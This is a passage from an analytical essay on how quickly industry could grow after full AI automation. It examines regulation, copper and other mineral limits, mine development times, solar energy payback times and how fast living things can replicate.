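Governments could slow the changeover or forbid parts of it, and they might have good reasons. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that society may do best to adopt a powerful technology gradually when its harms are uncertain and the companies using it would not suffer all of the harm themselves.

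Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would last for decades, because the gains from breaking them would be so large. From the 1780s Britain tried to keep its industrial lead by banning exports of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took both abroad anyway, and the government had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, than like the regulation of nuclear power.

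The British example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad. Stopping construction at home is much easier, because steelworks and power stations are too large to hide or smuggle in. Nuclear power may be the better comparison for the changeover, because energy is the slowest industry in Binder's model, and power plants need land, grid connections and official approval. Waiting for permits slows the changeover less than slow construction does, because it ties up no steel or machinery and companies can apply years ahead, but it would still delay the first round of plants.

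Binder argues that competition would defeat most restrictions. If one American state banned the robots, builders would move to another. If the United States held back and China didn't, China would soon have far more industry. With a doubling time of one year, a two-year lead means four times the production. Even if both countries held back, they would have to stop every other country from building or importing the machines. Participants in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discuss whether authoritarian states might have an advantage, which could let a country that lost the race to AGI still win the race to build industry.

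This is a strong argument against a permanent ban by a single country, but a weaker one against an agreement among the few governments that control the supply of advanced chips, as long as the automated economy still depends on them. Small countries would also have trouble starting alone, because the whole network of industries has to multiply and they would have to import most of it at first. Competition does not make every government act quickly, because leaders may not believe rapid growth is possible until they see a rival achieving it, and several years may have passed by then.

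Companies can be slow to adopt new technology even when nobody stops them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* describes the productivity J-curve, in which firms spend years reorganising and training staff before a new technology raises measured output. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms still use AI little or not at all, and that its effect on productivity has been small.

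Binder answers that companies have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet, and that AI workers would fit into firms more like new employees than like a new kind of machine. New companies could also build automated factories without waiting for old ones to change. The 12.5-year result, in which investors put in only 0.1% of output, suggests that these companies would need little cooperation. Binder calls a few years of slow adoption a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive. That is fair for the date at which industry reaches Earth's limit, but a four-year delay would nearly double the length of the changeover.

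### How likely a fast changeover is

Binder's tables can show that the materials and machines for rapid growth would be available, but not that people would choose to use them that way. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". The criticism is correct, although Binder tries to fill the gap with the argument about competition.

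Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth at about even, given nearly complete automation. They consider nine objections and rate each as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent such growth. These ratings are compatible with even odds because several small risks can combine into a large one. Five of the objections, including regulation, slow automation and unreliable AI, are rated merely unlikely. If each of the five had a 15% chance of being decisive and they were independent, the chance that none was would be 44%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to be right or wrong together, which would raise that figure. They consider any estimate below 20% for the likelihood of explosive growth unreasonably low.

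Explosive growth here means output doubling within 2.6 years. In Binder's central case, the economy passes that speed by its second doubling and later grows much faster, so even odds are probably too high for Binder's whole path. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* raises a more basic doubt about using growth models at all, warning that simplifications that are harmless in ordinary times may become decisive so far outside historical experience. Input-output tables avoid some of those simplifications, but nobody has tested them on an economy growing near this speed either.

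A first doubling in four to five years is a reasonable estimate for a large country that has full automation and is determined to grow. If hesitant investors and slow permitting delayed the build-out by five years, the first doubling would come nine or ten years after full automation.

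## Whether mining and raw materials would slow growth

Machines that build machines still need ore and fuel, and their supply could slow growth in three ways. The ground might not contain enough of some element. It might contain enough, but in deposits so poor that mining them takes far more machinery. Or mines might take too long to open, even on good deposits.

### How much is in the ground

The US Geological Survey publishes the standard figures for mineral resources and reserves. USGS (2026) defines a resource as a concentration of material that companies can extract profitably now or might be able to later. Resources include undiscovered deposits, which geologists infer from known geology. Reserves are the part of resources that companies could extract profitably at the time of the estimate.

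Reserves include only the ore that companies have found and can mine profitably, so they understate how much Earth holds. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Mines have produced 712 million tonnes since then, yet reserves have grown to 980 million because companies kept exploring and learned to work poorer ore. The estimate of total copper resources has also grown, from 1.6 billion tonnes in 1970 to 5 billion now. In *Copper*, Flanagan (2026) divides the current estimate into 1.5 billion tonnes in known deposits and 3.5 billion in undiscovered ones.

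At today's output of 23 million tonnes a year, copper reserves would last 43 years, and total resources of 5 billion tonnes would last 217. Both would run out much sooner in an industrial explosion. If mine output doubled every year, miners would use up today's reserves in just under five years and total resources in a little over seven, so the copper beyond today's reserves would add only about two years.

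Replacing reserves is also getting harder. S&P Global (2026) reports that the average copper drill hole is now about 600 metres deep, nearly 50% deeper than in 2010, and that more than 60% of the yearly increase in discovered copper comes from deposits around existing mines.

### What poorer ore costs

The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, so producing a tonne of copper now requires digging and grinding 200 tonnes of rock. If the content halves again, miners will need twice the rock and roughly twice the equipment for each tonne of copper. Smelting is barely affected, because mines first concentrate the ore to a standard copper content.

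Binder uses this rule and estimates of how much ore exists at each grade to calculate how much more capital the extractive industries would need in a larger economy. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would take about that much copper again. The table gives capital per unit of output as a multiple of today's.

| Material | Economy 2 times today's | 5 times | 10 times |
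|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | under 4, with seabed mining |
| Coal | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Natural gas | 1.3 | 2 | 3–4 |
| Oil | 2 | 3–5, if oil shale works | not possible |

Binder estimates that mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would realistically take two to three times as much capital over the first several doublings. Iron matters more because the fastest-growing economy would be built mostly of steel, but lower ore grades barely affect iron mining. Even the poorest iron ores contain about half as much metal as the best, so mining them takes at most 1.4 times as much capital.

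Together, the costlier metals lower the maximum growth rate by about 0.02 a year, from 0.79 to 0.77, which lengthens the doubling time by eight days. The effect is small because mining accounts for only about 4% of the supply chain for new capital. Binder considers even this estimate of the effect too high, since it assumes manufacturers never switch to cheaper materials.

The estimate covers only a tenfold expansion, though, or 3.3 of the nine doublings between 20 TW and 10 PW. By the end of that expansion, copper miners would have extracted more than 5 billion tonnes, and the marginal ore would contain about 0.15% copper. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that scarce metals have a "mineralogical barrier", which for copper is probably near 0.1%. Above that grade, the metal forms separate grains that a mill can sort from the rock. Below it, individual metal atoms sit inside the crystals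 of ordinary minerals, and freeing them requires breaking down the rock chemically, which takes perhaps 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Industry would therefore have to stop depending on copper, the tightest limit among the common metals, after about three doublings. Aluminium is the obvious replacement. According to Flanagan, it already substitutes for copper in products such as power cable, electrical equipment and radiators. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Aluminium motors and transformers are about 30% larger and heavier than copper ones. Aluminium makes up about 8% of Earth's crust. Smelting a tonne takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours, so making enough aluminium to replace all the copper now mined each year would use about 170 terawatt-hours, or only 0.6% of the world's electricity.

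Some minor metals are harder to supply because they occur mixed with others. Dysprosium, which helps the strong magnets in electric motors withstand heat, is such a small part of its ores that miners would have to extract 50 to 100 times as much other material to get it. They could stockpile or discard the rest. Motors can also use ferrite magnets or none at all, but ferrite stores only about a tenth as much magnetic energy, which would be a serious drawback in a robot's arm. Iridium is even scarcer. Mines produce 7 to 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 19 GW of one type of hydrogen-making equipment, although another type needs none.

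The seabed could provide more nickel and cobalt. One region of the Pacific, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose nodules, about twice the reserves on land. Nobody had mined such nodules commercially by 2025. Binder blames unfinished international rules, but machines would also have to work at depths of 4 to 6 kilometres.

### Why oil runs out first

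Copper stays in the wires made from it, but people burn most of the oil they extract. They have used 1,572 billion barrels, and companies could recover about 1,500 billion more with current technology.

Binder estimates that about a third of past oil use, or 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist today. Quadrupling this capital stock would mean adding three times as much again, which would take 1,500 billion barrels. That is all the oil left, not counting what people would use for driving or heating. Even doubling the stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including ordinary use during construction.

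The one-third share is a rough inference from how much of the economy goes into investment. Oil is also mostly a transport fuel, and electric trucks and excavators could do much of the same work. Companies already make liquid fuel from coal and natural gas, so industry would still have it if the oil wells ran dry. So far, 16% of the total recoverable gas has been used, compared with 51% of the oil. Coal resources exceed 10 trillion tonnes, but Binder warns that burning coal on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

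Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth far more than using poorer metal ores. Binder uses the 2017 tables, assumes emergency utilisation and leaves out anything that exists only for human workers. The maximum growth rate is then 1.15 a year with today's fuels, a doubling time of seven months, and 0.48 a year if solar panels of the present kind supply all energy, a doubling time of 17 months. Growth slows because the panels require so much capital, so better panels would reduce the slowdown.

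### Materials for a much larger solar supply

Binder also calculated how much mined material a very large solar power system would need. The design uses a thin film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts a year, with iron-air batteries and light transmission equipment. The table shows the material needed, in millions of tonnes, for three levels of average power, the highest of which would require covering all of Earth's land. The last column divides reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

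| Element | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources | Need equals reserves at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | at most 0.19 | unknown | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | 6.3 | at least 90,000 | 70 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | 6.0 | unknown | 0.5 PW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | at least 350 | 0.5 PW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 | 1.1 PW |
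| Lead | 6.1 | 60.6 | 361 | 95 | at least 2,000 | 1.6 PW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | at least 260,000 | 3.2 PW |
| Zinc | 2.1 | 21.0 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 | 11 PW |
| Carbon | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | at least 7,500,000 | 270 PW |

Demand for caesium and iodine exceeds reserves first, before today's 20 TW has doubled twice. Both are ingredients of perovskite, the light-absorbing layer in the panel.

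The caesium figure mostly reflects how little anyone has looked for the metal. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, found no reliable reserve data for individual countries and estimates that Americans use no more than a few tonnes of caesium chemicals a year. Rubidium can replace caesium in many applications but is no easier to obtain. Binder expects that engineers could design the absorber without caesium, which would be better than hoping for reserves to grow a hundredfold.

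The oceans contain more than enough iodine, about 90 billion tonnes according to Schnebele (2026), in *Iodine*. But seawater holds only 0.06 parts per million, so collecting the 91 million tonnes needed for 1 PW would mean processing about 1.5 million cubic kilometres of water, over 200 times the Amazon's annual discharge. Some seaweeds concentrate iodine to 0.45% of their dry weight, but growers would need to harvest 20 billion tonnes of dried seaweed. Binder says only that iodine from seawater would cost more, which seems to understate the difficulty.

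The system would need more copper than the 1.5 billion tonnes in known deposits once it passed 1.7 PW, with less than a third of the land covered. Binder also writes that copper would begin to run short only once panels cover most land, but that is true only if the undiscovered deposits exist. They would bring the total to 5 billion tonnes, enough for 5.7 PW. Demand for nickel, mostly for the batteries, would exceed known resources even earlier, at about 1.4 PW.

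The table leaves out the factories, robots and everything else that uses the power. It also counts each panel once, although the panels last only a year. Builders would have to recycle nearly all the material or mine the same quantities again every year.

Present-day equipment needs far more of the scarce metals. The clearest case is silver, which carries current across the face of an ordinary panel. In *Silver*, Hartingh (2026) puts world consumption at 35,700 tonnes in 2025 and the solar share of American consumption at 15%. If that share holds worldwide and installers added about 550 GW that year, as the recent trend suggests, each gigawatt took about 10 tonnes. Panels deliver only about 13% of their rated power on average, so an average terawatt needs around 76,000 tonnes of silver. World reserves of 610,000 tonnes would be enough for 8 TW, less than half of today's power use. Putting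 the panels in sunny deserts might double that. Manufacturers are already cutting the silver in each panel, and Binder's design contains none, so silver limits current models more than solar power itself.

The comparison for copper is cruder. About 23% of American copper goes into electrical and electronic products. If the same share applies to the 800 million tonnes mined so far worldwide, about 180 million tonnes serve an electricity supply that averages 3.5 TW, or 52 million tonnes per terawatt. Binder's system needs 0.9 million tonnes per terawatt. This comparison overstates the gap because the 52 million tonnes include copper in motors and appliances as well as in the power supply. At 52 million tonnes per terawatt, all 5 billion tonnes of copper would support only about 100 TW, so an electrical system built in today's proportions would have to switch to aluminium long before solar panels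 covered much land.

### Gold and silver from common rock

One objection to rapid growth is that industry would use up its good gold and silver ores, and that extracting today's output from ordinary rock would then cost more than the entire economy produces. The arithmetic is sound. Ordinary rock contains about 4 milligrams of gold per tonne. Mines produced 3,300 tonnes of gold in 2025 (Sheaffer 2026, *Gold*), so matching that would mean processing 825 billion tonnes of rock a year. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so the cost would exceed it if processing a tonne of rock cost more than about $140. That is quite believable for rock that has to be dissolved to release the metal. Silver would add nothing to the cost, since the same rock contains over twice as much silver as mines now produce.

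But industry needs very little of this gold. Electronics accounts for 7% of consumption, or roughly 300 tonnes a year, while jewellery takes 40% and most of the rest goes into bars, coins and central bank vaults. The US Treasury's 8,130 tonnes alone could supply electronics makers for 27 years at today's rate. Even if their demand doubled every year, current reserves of 66,000 tonnes would last seven years. Owners could also sell jewellery and bullion as the price rose.

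Recycling already supplies several times as much gold as electronics uses. *World's top 20 largest gold mines (2026 Updated)* (2026) reports a total supply of about 5,000 tonnes in 2025, of which mines produced 3,672, a higher estimate than Sheaffer's. Most of the rest was recycled. Manufacturers can also plate a cheaper metal with a thin layer of gold alloy, or use palladium or silver instead.

These responses can be slow. The average gold price rose by 38% in 2025, yet World Gold Council's *Total gold supply in 2025 increased 1% y/y* found only modest growth in both mining and recycling. Electronics makers used as much gold in the first nine months of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, perhaps because each device contains so little that its cost hardly matters. They would presumably try much harder to use less if the price rose a hundredfold.

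Silver is a tighter market because industry uses a larger share of it. The Silver Institute's *Global silver investment to remain strong in 2026* (2026) forecasts that demand will exceed supply for a sixth consecutive year. Miners obtain most silver as a by-product of lead, zinc, copper and gold, so they can't easily raise output when only silver's price rises. But an industrial explosion would expand copper and zinc mining anyway, and silver output would rise with it.

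### How long mines take to open

Mines take far longer to open than factories, which fast builders can finish in under a year. On average, 203 mines discovered and opened between 1990 and 2025 took 14 years to go from discovery to production, according to *From Discovery to Delay*, by Manalo (2026) for the data company S&P Global. Another 29 projects, not yet open, are scheduled to take nearly 30 years. S&P Global's figure for copper mines is 17.5 years.

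The time from discovering a deposit to opening a mine appears to be growing. Manalo (2025), in *From 6 years to 18 years*, found an average of 17.8 years for mines that opened between 2020 and 2024, nearly three times the figure for the 1990s. Part of the increase is probably an artefact of which mines were counted. If a study includes only deposits discovered since 1990, none of its mines that opened in the 1990s can have taken more than ten years. Comparing mines that opened in 2020–23 with those that opened about 15 years earlier avoids most of this problem and shows a smaller rise, from 12.7 to 17.9 years (Manalo, 2024).

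Only a small part of this time is construction. Crux Investor, using S&P Global's data, divides an average of 16.3 years into three stages:

| Stage | Years |
|---|---|
| Discovery, exploration and studies | 12.3 |
| Wait between the studies and construction | 1.7 |
| Construction to first production | 2.3 |

The longest stage mixes physical work, such as drilling, with analysis, permits and fundraising, and the figures don't separate them. Robots could drill many holes at once, AI could do the studies faster, and new mines would be easier to fund if they paid back quickly. Permits, which Manalo identifies as the main cause of delay for mines due to open from 2026, would be harder to speed up. Ecuador's government revoked the Loma Larga gold project's environmental licence in October 2025, four months after issuing it, because farmers and Indigenous groups feared for their water.

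Differences between countries also suggest that regulation affects how long mines take to develop as much as geology does. Mines take an average of 10 to 15 years to develop in Ghana, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Laos, compared with 20 in Australia (The Deep Dive, *US, Canada Among The Slowest In Mine Development Timelines, New Report Shows*). S&P Global (2024) puts the US average at almost 29 years, but includes projects that have not yet opened. Manalo (2025) gives 19.1 years for the United States.

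The first wave of new mines could skip most of the early work, because companies have already explored the deposits that make up today's reserves. If every mine instead took 16 years from discovery to first ore, the economy could not double every year, because it would have to grow 65,000-fold before a new deposit produced anything. Construction time is less of an obstacle, because companies can start more mines than they currently need. If materials wait on site for half of the 2.3 years of construction and the economy grows at 0.79 a year, companies would have to commit about 2.5 times as much mining equipment as they would without the delay. The extra equipment and poorer ores would together probably lower the growth rate by less than 0.1 a year.

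For at least the first few doublings of industry, permitting and public opposition are more likely than geology to cause a metal shortage. The number of mining permits would have to double each time industry did, and opposition would probably grow as mines spread to more places. A government that wanted rapid growth could approve sites in advance, but it would have to override more of its own citizens each year.

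Until the first new mines open, manufacturers would have to rely on existing ones. American mines run at about 85% of capacity, so they could produce perhaps 18% more. Redirecting metal from construction would help more. Building construction takes 42% of American copper, electrical and electronic products take 23%, and industrial machinery takes 7%. If builders postponed most homes and offices, the copper available for machines and electrical equipment could roughly double. A company that already had a permit and began construction on the first day of full automation would open its mine after about 2.3 years. The first doubling takes 4.3 years in Binder's central case for the changeover from today's economy, so the mine would open before that doubling was complete. Later, the economy would double in less time than a mine now takes to build, so companies would have to start new mines well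 ahead of demand.

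## The fastest replication that energy and biology allow

Mining ore, refining it and shaping the metal all take energy, and so does building the equipment that supplies the energy. Energy payback time is how long a power source takes to deliver the energy that went into building it, and it limits growth however cheap robots and factories become. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and delivers 10 MJ a day, so that its payback time, τ, is ten days. If the owner spends all of that energy on making more panels, each panel adds a tenth of a panel a day, and the stock grows at

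λ = 1 / τ = 0.1 a day

which doubles it in 6.9 days. If only a share s of the energy goes into new panels, λ falls to s / τ.

### Running industry on today's solar panels

Binder calculates growth rates of 1.15 a year for fossil fuels and 0.48 a year for present-day solar panels. At those rates, the nine doublings from 20 TW to 10 PW would take a little over five years with fossil fuels and 13 years with solar panels.

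The payback times of individual industries show the cause. Binder defines an industry's payback time as the time its plant takes to produce as much of the industry's product as it took to build the plant, including what suppliers used.

| Industry | Payback with today's fuels | Payback if everything runs on solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
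| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Building a power station now takes little electricity, because many of the furnaces and trucks in its supply chain burn fuel directly. In an all-electric economy, the power industry would have to supply that energy too, and solar panels need much more equipment for the energy they deliver. An energy payback time of 1.6 years caps the growth rate λ at 0.64 per year, so the economy would take at least 13 months to double even if energy were the only limit on growth. At Binder's growth rate of 0.48 per year, about three-quarters of all electricity would go into expanding the power supply.

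Engineers who study individual panels mostly find shorter payback times. Frischknecht (2022), in *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems*, gives 1.2 years for silicon panels on European roofs and 0.9 years for cadmium telluride panels. Those roofs get little sun. Stucki, Götz and colleagues (2024), in *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV Systems*, assume that a similar system generates 975 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year per kilowatt of capacity, which is 11% of what it would generate in constant full sun.

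Large solar farms have shorter energy payback times. *An Updated Life Cycle Assessment of Utility-Scale Solar Photovoltaic Systems* (NLR, then called NREL, 2024) gives a range from 0.5 years in Phoenix to 1.2 in Seattle, with a benchmark of 0.6 in Kansas. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the current figure at about a year, depending on location.

Most of these studies use a convention that doesn't suit an economy without fuel. They measure payback in primary energy. American power stations turn about 35% of the energy they take in into electricity, so NREL treats a panel that generates 35 MJ of electricity as having repaid 100 MJ of fuel. If manufacturers had to replace every joule of fuel with a joule of electricity, they could no longer count that bonus. Kansas's grid is 32.3% efficient, so the benchmark would become

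0.6 / 0.323 = 1.9 years

The true figure lies between 0.6 and 1.9 years, because some of the fuel in the original total was used to generate electricity, which panels can supply directly. Binder's 1.6 years is near the top of that range.

For silicon panels, a lower figure seems more likely, since making them already takes a lot of electricity. According to *How absorber chemistry shapes sustainability, stability and end-of-life options* (2026), smelting a kilogram of silicon from quartz takes 11–13 kWh, purifying it takes about 70 kWh in the newest plants, and growing it into a crystal takes about 30 kWh more. Older plants used 90–140 kWh for purification. Philipps and Warmuth report that the efficiency of commercial silicon modules also rose from about 17% to almost 25% in ten years.

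Published payback times may fall further as the underlying data are updated. TaiyangNews' *IEA PVPS Updates PV Life Cycle Data for Sustainability* reports that the programme behind the European figures has made its largest update of public manufacturing data in over a decade. If payback in delivered electricity were one year, the cap on λ would rise from 0.64 to 1.0. However, NREL's figures cover solar farms without batteries, which supply nothing at night. A doubling time of 17 months is therefore a cautious estimate for an economy running on today's panels, but nothing in the published studies suggests that it is badly wrong.

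### A solar film that lasts one year

Manufacturers build today's panels to survive outdoors for 25 years or more, which makes them heavy. A fast-growing economy has little use for durable panels or other durable equipment. Binder calculated how quickly a power system could generate the energy used to build it if engineers designed it to copy itself as fast as possible and had decades of progress to draw on. Binder chose solar power because wind and hydropower can't grow large enough, fossil fuels run out and warm the climate, and nuclear plants take too long to build.

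Making the materials more efficiently would help only a little. Chemistry sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic, calculated from the Gibbs free energy. The best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on that. Using less material would save much more energy. The energy needed to make a kilogram differs by up to about tenfold among most solids, while one panel layer can be thousands of times thinner than another that does the same job.

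Binder's panel is the same film used in the estimates of mineral demand, weighing about 100 grams per square metre. It is mostly plastic, more like the sheeting farmers spread over soil than a framed glass panel, and robots would roll it out and pin it down with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light. About half the energy needed to make the film goes into the plastic around them, and nearly a third goes into the coatings that keep out moisture.

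The film takes 4.1 MJ per square metre to make. A silicon wafer 0.15 millimetres thick weighs about 350 grams per square metre, so at 110 kWh per kilogram it takes roughly 140 MJ per square metre, excluding the glass and frame.

A sunny site receives an average of about 200 watts per square metre over a full day and night. If the film converts 25% of that and loses a fifth of the result to dust, heat and wiring, it delivers

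200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

At that rate it pays back its 4.1 MJ in 28 hours. The rest of the power system takes much longer.

Storage comes from iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and let the metal rust as they discharge. Building them takes 3.8 MJ for each megajoule they can deliver. Supplying one watt for a 12-hour night takes 0.043 MJ, so building the battery for each watt takes about 0.16 MJ. Iron-air batteries return only 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion, so the system needs about a third more film to make up the loss. Binder still prefers them because lithium-ion batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

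Moving the power costs the most. An aluminium line at 500,000 volts, including its steel towers, takes 0.44 MJ for every kilowatt it carries one kilometre. Over 1,000 km that comes to 0.44 MJ per watt, four times the cost of the film. The full system takes 0.90 MJ per watt at that distance:

| Part of the system (1,000 km, with storage) | MJ per watt delivered | Days to pay back |
|---|---|---|
| Solar film | 0.15 | 1.8 |
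| Cables, converters and transmission line | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Batteries | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

Without batteries, the system takes 1.7 days to generate the energy used to build it if industry uses the power on site, and 43 days if industry is 3,000 km away. With batteries, it takes 4.3 and 28 days. Batteries save energy on the longest routes because they let the line carry a steady current. A line that carries nothing at night and a peak at noon needs about two and a half times as much conductor for the same average power.

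Binder warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously but considers an energy payback time of around ten days fairly robust, because the energy is spread over many materials and parts. Even if making each material took only the chemical minimum of energy, the 1,000 km system would still need 3.4 days to pay back its energy.

### Adding the factories

An energy payback time of 10.4 days would let the power supply double in about a week if building factories took no energy. But factories also take energy to build, and a fast-growing economy has little time to recover it.

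Aluminium smelting shows how fast growth increases the energy needed for production. Binder's smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules (TJ, a million MJ) to build, and the 810 tonnes of aluminium it makes in a year take about 62 TJ. Making about 16 days' worth of aluminium therefore takes as much energy as building the cell. Spread over decades of use, the energy used to build the cell would add little to the total. But in an economy growing at rate λ, the average age of equipment is 1/λ. If everything doubled every 16 days, the average cell would be 23 days old, and building cells would add about 70% to the energy needed to make the aluminium.

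Binder repeats this for 36 processes. With λ measured per day, the result for the 1,000 km system with storage is

payback time = 10.4 + 154λ days

Growth is as fast as possible when λ times the payback time equals 1, so

154λ² + 10.4λ = 1

which gives λ = 0.054 a day and a doubling time of 13 days.

Delays lengthen this to 16 days. Most materials spend a few hours in each process, but copper and nickel take a week to refine electrically. Panels that robots lay in the evening also have to wait for sunrise. Binder estimates that most factories would take two to three weeks to build. Aluminium cells and porcelain kilns would take up to five weeks, because their linings crack if they heat up too fast.

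| Design | Payback time (days) | Doubling time if factories are free | With factories | With factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 1.2 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, storage | 4.3 | 3.0 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km line, no storage | 12.3 | 8.5 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km line, storage | 10.4 | 7.2 days | 13 days | 16 days |

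For the simplest design, factories and delays affect growth far more than the film does. Once the film takes only a day or two to generate the energy used to make it, thinning it further would hardly speed up growth.

These figures assume that suppliers are next door to each other. Even if materials sat idle for up to 12 days between processes, the doubling time would stay between about ten days and a month.

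The factory designs are the least certain part of the calculation. Binder used Claude to work out the lightest plant that could perform each process for a year. For most processes, today's plants take one to six times as much energy to build, relative to the energy they handle, as these designs. Today's trucks take 19 times as much, because the trucks in the design would run day and night. With today's factory equipment, the doubling time before delays rises from 13 days to 32. A month or somewhat more is therefore a better-supported limit than two weeks.

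Several parts of the system are also unproven. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, so 25% in a mass-produced film is plausible. But nobody makes this film at scale or has shown that it would survive a year of sun, rain and wind. The battery needs a catalyst that has run for only hundreds of hours in tests, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only slightly, from 55% to about 50%.

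If the film lasted three months instead of a year, an economy that doubled annually would have to replace it four times a year. Each replacement would take 1.8 days of output, so together they would use only about 2% of the energy supply. Recycling that much film would be harder than supplying the energy to replace it.

### What still limits the rest of the economy

These doubling times are for the energy supply alone. They mean that energy need not stop industry from doubling in a few weeks, but other industries might.

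By Binder's input-output tables, if energy were free and everything else kept its present methods, the maximum growth rate would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, a doubling time of five and a half months. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Replacing today's panels with the film could therefore cut the economy's doubling time from 17 months to about six, saving roughly nine years over nine doublings. To get near 16 days, engineers would have to redesign the rest of industry as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the power supply.

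Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. Vehicles, robots and chips are harder to judge, because they need long supply chains and precise manufacturing, and their minimum cost can't be calculated from the energy in a few materials. For example, making a robot motor that turns accurately takes far more work than you would expect from the chemistry of its metal.

### How fast living things multiply

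Living things show that complicated objects can copy themselves much faster than any factory does.

| Organism | Approximate doubling time in good conditions |
|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, the fastest known bacterium | 10 minutes |
| *E. coli*, a gut bacterium | 20 minutes |
| Fastest algae and cyanobacteria | 2 hours |
| Fruit flies | 1 day |
| Rats | 6 weeks |

In their Forethought note, Davidson and Hadshar base their limit of days or weeks for robots on animals. At 29°C a fruit fly grows from egg to adult in seven days and can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 in eight days, or 6.7 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to bacteria, because machines that rebuild an economy would have to respond to their surroundings and do complicated tasks. They admit that flies may also be too weak and simple, and that nobody can program a fly's brain, so they offer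 rats as a more cautious comparison.

The comparison still favors animals because a rat eats grain that a plant has already made, much as a workshop buys finished motors. Rats would look a lot slower if the time and land needed to grow the grain counted too. Algae are a fairer model for a self-sufficient economy because they build themselves from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, does the same and can double in a couple of days. But as Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances.

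Being tiny helps microbes multiply quickly, because molecules travel only short distances and every cell contains the machinery to make another. The energy needed to make their dry matter isn't unusually low. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) reports that microbes make about a ten-thousandth of a gram of dry matter per joule, which is 10 MJ per kilogram. Binder uses 13 MJ per kilogram for steel and 28 for common plastics.

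### Whether evolution has reached the limit

Some critics object to treating animals' doubling times as a limit on how fast machines could multiply. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction in a particular environment, and it could use only materials that cells can make. Cars can go faster than cheetahs, and a capable designer might similarly build something that multiplies faster than a fruit fly.

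But evolution seems to have brought bacteria fairly close to the fastest replication their chemistry allows. A cell's proteins are made by ribosomes, molecular machines that are themselves partly protein. Before a cell can divide, each ribosome has to make the equivalent of another ribosome's protein, which means joining about 7,400 amino acids. The fastest known ribosomes join 20 a second, so this takes about six minutes, while the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles in about ten.

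Mehta and Kondev derive a similar limit from physics. Molecules have to meet by drifting through a liquid, and each reaction then has to get over an energy barrier, which happens at a rate proportional to

e^(−ΔE / kT)

where ΔE is the height of the barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. With a barrier of 0.5 electronvolts, they calculate a minimum doubling time of 480 seconds, close to the fastest observed. At 0.4 it falls to about ten seconds, and at 1 it rises to around 3,000 years. This sensitivity makes the method poor at predicting an exact limit. It also means that a modest improvement in catalysts could make a molecular replicator much faster than any bacterium, so long as nothing else held it back.

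Biology therefore gives no firm upper or lower limit on how fast machines could multiply. Flies show that doubling in days is physically possible for something that can move and sense, but machines need manufactured parts, such as copper wire and ball bearings, that flies do not.

One proposal is to breed something like fruit flies in huge numbers, then use a process like metamorphosis to merge their tissue into large working animals that would build ordinary mines and factories. Insects rebuild their bodies as they mature, but nobody has fused many of them into one large animal, and the insects would need an enormous supply of food. The factories the animals built would still grow no faster than other factories.

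### Thermodynamic limits on copying

Physicists have also looked for a limit that would apply to any replicator, living or mechanical. In 2013 Jeremy England derived a minimum for the heat a system must release when it copies itself. In simplified form,

Q / kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g / δ)

where Q is the heat released per copy, ΔS is the change in the system's internal entropy (a measure of disorder, here in units of k), g is the growth rate, and δ is the rate at which copies fall apart again. The usual interpretation is that a replicator that grows faster or lasts longer has to release more heat.

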